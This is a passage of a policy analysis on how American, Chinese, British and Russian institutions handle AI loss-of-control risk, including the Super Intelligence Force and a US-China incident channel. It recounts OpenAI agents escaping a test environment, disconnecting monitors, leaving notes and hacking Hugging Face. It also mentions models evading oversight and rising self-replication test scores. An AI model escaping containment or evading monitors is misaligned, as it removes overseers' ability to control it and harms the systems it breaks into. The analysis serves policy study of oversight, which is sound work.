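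The officials in this scenario have heard of the risk of losing control of AI and don't dismiss it, but they concentrate on misuse and competition with China, which they consider more urgent. This was a fairly good guess at official attitudes in 2026, though the real AI agents were much weaker than the AI in the scenario.

The study made ten recommendations. Most of them concern institutions inside the United States, and by November 2026 the government had made some progress on these:

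| Recommendation | Closest measure by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular interviews with employees of AI companies | Talks between the new task force and the companies |
| A hotline with staff who understand AI emergencies | Hugging Face called the FBI; officials are reviewing how companies report incidents |
| Government auditors inside the companies | Outside auditors, under a voluntary accord |
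| An AI emergency response unit | A task force that coordinates policy and writes a report |
| Plans with agreed triggers for action | A review of the government's ability to respond |
| Regular emergency drills | Occasional exercises by CISA, the Army and others |
| Protection of model weights | Prosecutions over AI technology, and an effort to coordinate them |
| Clear responsibilities for each agency | One official in charge of coordination |

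Most of the measures in the second column began only after the summer's incidents, and several are studies of what the government should do.

Government auditors would probably have made the biggest difference in July. Wasil and colleagues modelled them on the resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. An auditor might well have missed the escape, since OpenAI's own employees did. But the government would have heard of it directly from an auditor at OpenAI by 19 July at the latest. The auditor might also have learned of the notes and disconnected monitors, which nobody outside OpenAI could have reported.

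A hotline would have been less useful, because the victim found someone to call without one. It would mainly help worried employees. They may notice a problem weeks before there is a victim, but may not know whether anyone they reach through the FBI's ordinary channels will understand it.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, President Trump met the heads of leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, at the White House. They agreed to adopt internal safety controls, submit to external audits and discuss safety standards regularly, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. The accord is voluntary, so if an auditor found a serious problem, the company could still legally keep training.

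Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which will coordinate federal AI policy and report to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Clayton is the chair, and the vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who runs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth are members, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Trump's previous AI adviser, David Sacks, take part from outside government.

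Clayton is not an AI specialist. He was a corporate lawyer for more than twenty years, chaired the SEC in Trump's first term, and was a federal prosecutor in New York before he became intelligence chief in August, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Michael was a senior executive at Uber, and Kupor helped build the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Both know how technology companies work, which should help in negotiations, but they don't obviously have the expertise in AI threats that Wasil and colleagues wanted.

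The Force's charter covers risks to banks, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services, as well as biological threats. Its members will examine how companies report break-ins and jailbreaks to the government, and whether the law should require them to. This responds to what went wrong over the summer. A legal duty to report an escape within a day or two might have alerted officials to the warning signs in May. But a company can't report an escape it hasn't noticed, so the duty would work best alongside a requirement to monitor tests properly.

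The report will also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible downsides of too much regulation. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the Force will look for improvements the government can make under its existing powers. The government would not have to wait for Congress to make these changes, but its existing powers were poorly suited to dealing with the July attack.

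At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force adopted its charter and asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". Clayton said afterwards that the group had agreed on a way to see that companies implement the accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). He expects rules to develop through dialogue and has pointed to risk management at the SEC and the Federal Reserve. This comparison makes the Force look somewhat stronger than it is, because those regulators can punish a bank or broker that stops cooperating.

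Two House Democrats have made similar criticisms of the Force. Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and Josh Gottheimer wondered whether it would produce real protections or publicity. The report is due shortly after the Congress elected on 3 November takes office in January, so any new law will probably have to come from that Congress.

### Taking charge of the danger or of the race

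The Force could mean that the security services are finally taking charge of the danger from AI. The intelligence chief leads it, is in contact with the companies, and has ordered studies, at least one of which could deal with loss of control. Anyone who predicted that agencies would step in after a frightening incident could reasonably say they were right.

Trump gave the Force a different main purpose, to make sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes Clayton explaining his priorities to The Wall Street Journal. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, because falling behind increases both known and unknown risks, especially from adversaries. He added that "being first will better enable us to address those risks".

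Clayton thinks the way to reduce the danger is to win the race, much as Aschenbrenner argued in 2024. This is plausible for dangers from a rival, such as a Chinese cyberattack that uses better AI than America has.

The summer's incidents are awkward for this argument because the agents came from OpenAI, one of the world's leading AI companies. Being ahead did not keep them inside their test environment. Competition may even have contributed, if it led OpenAI to run more tests than its staff could follow. Clayton's reasoning would apply better to loss of control if he had said what the United States would do with its lead, such as slowing down when tests go wrong. His public statements on the Force so far don't include such a commitment.

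His words therefore favor the second interpretation, though the charter gives some support to the first. The recommendations on incident reporting and model control will be a better test than the Force's name or its first meeting.

The *restraint* assumption is also worth watching. DiMolfetta (2026) observes in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the intelligence chief will now lead discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. US intelligence agencies have also sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models, according to a Washington Post report cited by Outlook India. The agencies have the secrecy and technical skill for the work, but they also want to use the best models themselves. Hegseth's place on the Force adds to this conflict of interest, since he had threatened Anthropic for refusing to remove limits on military use.

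### Prosecutors and senators

The Justice Department set up its own task force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Its members include representatives of the FBI and the department's National Security Division. The National Law Review lists six tasks:

- organise the department's criminal and civil cases about AI;
- prevent its offices from getting in each other's way;
- recommend priorities for enforcement;
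- deal with the Super Intelligence Force and other agencies;
- take over the work of an AI task force from January and coordinate civil lawsuits;
- write guidance for prosecutors and advise on new laws.

The memorandum concentrates on misuse by foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies that commit fraud or other crimes. A company whose agents hacked somebody might fall into the last group if its conduct was unlawful, but that legal question remained open after July. Otherwise, the memorandum lists only threats in which a person misuses AI. This resembles the blind spot that the Los Alamos researchers described.

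Better coordination should help the FBI connect incidents that look unrelated in separate field offices. It might also slow investigators down, because the task force can ask other offices to notify it before they open a case, file charges or settle. The National Law Review notes that the department has removed approval requirements to speed up some cases.

On 17 November, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton asking for a national effort against AI-enabled cyberattacks (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). They gave four recent examples. AI had found serious old flaws in PHP, software that runs millions of websites. Unauthorised AI agents had accessed customer accounts at major American banks, and the banks couldn't always tell whether a customer had sent them. Japan had suffered a series of damaging attacks. A Chinese model had tried to contact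 a server in China during a security test, though the test didn't show that anyone had intended harm.

The senators want CISA to help hospitals, utilities and small businesses get AI tools that find and repair flaws. They also want the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, to write rules for defensive AI agents, covering secure test environments, limits on what agents can access, and constant monitoring. They proposed a national challenge to shorten the time between discovering a serious flaw and protecting people from it.

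Many of these measures would have helped in July. A properly isolated test environment might have contained the agents, and constant monitoring could have revealed the escape sooner. The letter is therefore better evidence for *right threat* than the Justice Department's memorandum, especially since it comes from senators of both parties. But the senators treat unruly agents mainly as a computer security problem. They don't ask Clayton to consider limits on training more powerful models, and stronger defences would protect systems for less time if those models improved faster than defenders could install patches.

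### Agencies that share less with one another

Clayton also has to rebuild cooperation among the agencies he oversees. Reuters reported on 3 November that intelligence sharing across the federal government and with Congress had slowed in Trump's second term and sometimes stopped, citing eight current and former officials and people with knowledge of the matter. NDTV published the story as *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump*.

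The most serious problem where AI is concerned is at the National Intelligence Council, which combines the views of the 18 intelligence agencies. In 2025 the CIA stopped writing assessments with the council during a dispute with Clayton's predecessor, Tulsi Gabbard. The council also lost staff and took longer to produce its assessments. Some analysts began to avoid contradicting the White House because they feared retaliation. In a separate dispute late that year, the FBI withheld some intelligence from the National Counterterrorism Center for several weeks.

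The worst of the dispute may be over. The CIA says it participates fully in the council's work, and Clayton's office says the number of assessments is close to normal. Clayton has resumed briefing Congress on election threats. According to a later version of the Reuters story, which the Drudge Retort excerpts, the CIA has also resumed writing some assessments with the council.

Some of the lost experience will be harder to replace. By September 2025, the administration had forced out the heads of the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, the NSA's deputy head and the council's acting chair, according to *The War on American Intelligence*, an article from the British defence institute RUSI. The article is openly hostile to these changes, but the departures are a matter of record.

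None of these reports concerns AI directly, and the officials who spoke to Reuters did not say which subjects analysts were avoiding. But poor intelligence sharing would do more harm on AI than on most subjects. The FBI may hear from a company that AI agents have hacked, the NSA may know what the underlying model can do, and the CIA may have a source inside a Chinese project with the same problem. Each agency might consider its own evidence too uncertain to take to the president. An analyst who saw all three could recognise a wider loss of control, but would have to tell a White House committed to being first in AI that the leading American models were part of the danger.

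## China, Britain and contacts between the powers

If a Chinese company lost control of an AI system, American agencies could not inspect the company or order it to stop. Chinese officials would have to notice the problem, deal with it, and decide whether to tell anyone abroad. If they told the United States, the president would have to decide whether to believe them.

### Who would act in China

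AI companies in China deal mostly with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet. Since 2023, developers have had to register chatbots and similar products with the authorities before offering them to the public. The Ministry of State Security catches foreign spies and runs its own abroad, so it probably supplies much of what Chinese leaders know about American laboratories. The People's Liberation Army develops and buys AI for the armed forces. These bodies answer to Communist Party commissions on national security, cyberspace and the military, all of which Xi Jinping chairs.

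If Xi were convinced of a danger, he could act faster than an American president, who has to worry about courts and Congress. Convincing him may be the harder part, because bad news has to pass through officials who could be punished for delivering it. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the disease later named Covid-19. An engineer who found that a celebrated Chinese model was evading its monitors might fear the same treatment.

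The *means* assumption looks stronger in China than almost anywhere else. In July 2021, the CAC ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi, days after Didi sold shares in New York, and a year later it fined the company about $1.2 billion. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes gentler tools, including security reviews, state contracts and decisions about who gets computing power. It argues that because Beijing has so many of these tools, "state steering" of AI companies is more likely than outright seizure. The best laboratories depend on elite engineers, open research and paying customers, and a nationalised laboratory could lose all of them.

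Chinese officials who worry about damaging their best companies will hesitate to order a shutdown that may prove unnecessary. American officials have the same worry, and unlike Chinese officials, they would first have to interpret an export law broadly enough to cover a chatbot.

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. This may protect Chinese secrets, but it also cuts off the informal conversations in which an engineer might mention that something had gone wrong.

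### What Chinese documents say about losing control

In September 2025, a national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 under the CAC's guidance. One of its principles is preventing loss of control. The first version, from 2024, had already described an AI that might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, mentions AI alongside hazards such as epidemics and cyberattacks. Two months later, Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

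These documents give some support to the *right threat* assumption, and they describe loss of control more plainly than the American government usually does. But the framework is guidance rather than law, and including a hazard in a plan doesn't show that anyone has practised for it.

Chinese officials also use the word "control" for several different things. For censors, it includes stopping chatbots from criticising the party, which they take very seriously, and much of the registration process concerns what models say. According to the Cairo Review article, "self-reliant and controllable" technology partly means technology that makes China less dependent on foreigners, while "safe, reliable, controllable" military AI leaves final authority with the state. Counting how often officials write "controllable" would therefore exaggerate their concern about runaway AI. Another slogan, "coordinating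 development and security", calls for both but does not specify which takes priority when they conflict.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

If China isn't trying to build superintelligence first, the United States has more time to be careful and loses its strongest excuse for racing. Rendall and colleagues think China probably isn't, judging from public behaviour. They see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States constructed nearly all of the story about a Chinese race to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit when Washington believes this story. China's "AI Plus" policy fits their view, since it aims to spread AI through industry and public services.

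Their paper mentions the contrary evidence only in a footnote, which cites an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Ten days before that report, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had called superintelligence the ultimate goal and AGI a stage on the way to it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says the United States has an advantage, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

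Chinese companies are clearly competing to build better AI. People disagree about whether the state has made superintelligence a national goal, and the evidence on chips fits either view. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy with a licence. A government desperate to win within two years would probably take every chip it could get. But one that expected a long contest might accept a slow start to build up its own chip industry, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is doing this. A shortage of chips may also make a country look as if it doesn't want to race.

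Outsiders can see only part of this. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so foreign researchers can test those models for dangerous abilities. They can't test models that a company keeps for internal use, or read what the Ministry of State Security tells Xi about American progress. Western intelligence agencies presumably know more, but they took sixteen years to learn the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The public evidence favours Rendall and colleagues' view of the present, but it wouldn't reveal a secret decision to race made last month.

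American behaviour could also affect how China responds. The Cairo Review article cites reports from June 2026 that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. A Chinese official who read them could reasonably conclude that American AI companies were already part of a military project. The article warns that safety measures which also deny technology to China will look to Beijing like containment, and may lead both governments to tie their laboratories more closely to the state.

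### Britain's testers and MI5

Britain understands the danger well but has little power over the companies that might cause it. The government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute belongs to a civilian department but has had close ties to the intelligence services from the start. The director of GCHQ sat on the advisory board of the taskforce that became the institute, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. Its researchers can therefore take a worrying result to intelligence officials who already know who they are.

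The institute tests leading models, often before release. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it said its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined. It also reported that models' success rate on tests of the skills needed to copy themselves across the internet had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. Those tests use simplified settings, and the institute thought models were unlikely to be able to copy themselves in the real world at that time. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 incident report from the institute as part of their evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them.

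On 16 October 2025, MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, said in his annual speech on threats to Britain that his service had to think about autonomous AI systems that might evade human oversight and control. He said he wasn't predicting anything out of a Hollywood film, but that it would be reckless to ignore the harm AI could do, even if it never meant to do any.

The speech is among the best evidence that security services can see this danger. The head of a domestic security service described a threat with no hostile person behind it, nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But he gave it a short passage in a speech mostly about terrorists and hostile states, and a service can think about a threat without having a plan to stop it.

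Britain would have trouble carrying out such a plan alone. Companies voluntarily let the institute test their models, and most of them are American. A British government could restrict a model at home or send police to a laboratory in London, but it couldn't switch off a data centre in Texas. Britain's best contribution may be to give American officials a warning they don't want to hear. The two countries' intelligence services trust each other enough for such a warning to reach the right people, though the Americans would still decide what to do about it.

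### Russia

Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, which suggests he thought of AI mainly as a contest. Russia has since fallen far behind. Rendall and colleagues point out that letting machines make nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions. Russia matters even without a leading AI company, because a false alarm in its early warning system could lead to nuclear war.

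Trump met Putin and Xi together in Shenzhen in November 2026, the first time the three had met as a group. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. The new AI incident channel is between the United States and China, so if AI agents got into Russian military networks, Washington would have to use the older lines to Moscow, which were set up with missiles in mind.

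### The channel announced in September

American and Chinese officials have talked about AI since 2023, with long gaps. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster's CCTV News, gives the main dates. After Xi met President Biden near San Francisco in 2023, the governments agreed to hold talks, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Lima, the two leaders affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026.

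When Xi visited Washington in September, they agreed on a US-China dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. These match closely on the main points, but the accounts have differed in small ways since:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
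| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which the White House says both leaders agreed to use | "AI" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Limits agreed in Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails", according to Trump | Closer cooperation on AI and prevention of security risks |
| Military AI | People involved in any military decision, according to Bessent | AI must remain under human control |

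The different names are mostly harmless, since officials on each side know what the other means. But they could cause problems in a text that defined an incident, if Chinese officials took "super intelligence" to exclude an ordinary hacking agent.

The statements also left out practical details. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) notes that the White House text did not name the agencies that would run the channel or the incidents that would require its use. Before the summit, Bessent had said the two sides were discussing uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer at each end.

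So far, economic officials have done much of the visible work. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes AI as a subject of the two countries' trade talks shortly before the September summit, and Bessent has since been the main American official speaking about the dialogue. It helps that these officials meet often and know one another, but they aren't the people who would investigate a cyberattack. It is also unclear how Bessent's dialogue fits with the Super Intelligence Force, which the intelligence chief leads.

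### What happened in November

Trump and Xi discussed AI again, on schedule, in Shenzhen on 19 November. On 10 November, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to share their best ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether this promised exchange took place, because accounts of the summit describe a conversation between the leaders and don't establish that specialists compared tests.

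It is also unclear whether the channel is operating. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, had told CCTV by early October that he understood it was already working. Five weeks later, Bessent was still describing it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

Trump's language changed more than the policy did. In September, he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted America to keep its lead. On 20 November, he told reporters that the problem with super intelligence was that "it may be too super", and that he and Xi would set up joint guardrails, but he gave no details. *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026) reports that when NBC asked what the minimum limits would be, Trump answered that they hadn't discussed definitions. Still, a president who worries that the technology itself may be too powerful is closer to meeting the *right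 threat* assumption than one who worries only about China.

Bessent described the most specific result, an understanding that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) gives the broader Chinese wording, that AI should remain under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, by 28 November, neither government had explained how the military promise would work or be monitored.

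A person can take part in a decision and still get it wrong because of an AI. CCTV repeated a CNN report that an American military chatbot had misidentified the cargo of a merchant ship as nuclear material. Forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer checked the report and found that an analyst had written it with AI's help. People were involved at every stage, and the mistake still came close to causing an armed confrontation. (A Chinese state broadcaster has its own reasons for repeating this story, but an American network reported it first.)

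The summit did not slow the competition. Three days before it, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures. The day after the summit, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. After September, McGuire had suggested that such limited results might be close to the most the relationship could bear, and little happened in November to contradict him.

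Contacts like these can also end suddenly. In July 2024, China suspended talks with the United States on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. A quarrel over chips could similarly disrupt a dialogue run by economic officials.

### What a crisis channel could do

A channel could be most useful for correcting a false accusation. In RAND's exercises, players who blamed China prepared for conflict, while players who blamed a rogue AI wanted China's help. A call from Beijing in the first few hours might persuade American officials to seek China's help instead of preparing for conflict. Experts cited by VOA expect governments to use the channel for cases such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers, or an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution adds that both leaders should be told quickly about anything involving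 the control of nuclear weapons.

A denial alone would achieve little, because a guilty government would say the same thing. Suppose AI agents on American servers break into a Chinese power company, and Chinese analysts think there is a 60% chance that the NSA sent them. A denial from Washington would barely change that estimate. But suppose Washington also hands over records of what the agents did. If an innocent government would do this 90% of the time, and a guilty one would produce convincing forgeries 20% of the time, the chance that the NSA sent the agents falls to 25%.

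Those records might expose an American company's secrets or a weakness in its model that Chinese hackers could use. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. The two sides could agree in advance on what a record must show and remove the rest, which would be far easier than arguing during an emergency.

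A government could also use the channel to warn the other side before it acts. If American officials had to disconnect undersea cables to contain an AI, Chinese commanders might think Washington was preparing for war. A message an hour earlier, with an explanation and an expected end time, would make that mistake less likely. It might also persuade Beijing to close its own end of the cables.

None of this works if the government doesn't know what has happened. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until about a week after the attack ended. If the victim had been a Chinese company, an American official who answered the line on 14 July would have said in good faith that he knew nothing about it. A few days later he would have had to correct himself, and Beijing might not have believed the correction. Triolo therefore thinks both countries first need rules that make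 AI companies report serious incidents to their own governments. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

A channel between governments also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that it said was spying, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government can also choose not to call, as the American players did in the Red Horizon exercise when they kept an AI incident secret. A government that had sabotaged a rival's project, as MAIM recommends, could even use the channel to blame the sabotage on a runaway agent.

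A channel therefore helps mainly with the *escalation* assumption, and only when both governments want to avoid a fight. Neither government can use it to find a hidden project or stop a dangerous one, and it doesn't give either side a reason to slow down. Regular talks between technical staff would be more useful than a line that leaders used once a year, because the staff could learn what a normal fault looks like in the other country's reports.

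Rendall and colleagues suggest going further and giving away methods for keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet bomb that was stolen or set off by accident could have killed Americans. No country gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, and a government could share control methods without a treaty or inspectors. But a method that makes an AI follow instructions reliably may also make it a better product or weapon, whereas permissive action links don't make a warhead more powerful. Security agencies on both sides would have to agree to give a rival that advantage, even though a large part of their job is to protect such advantages.
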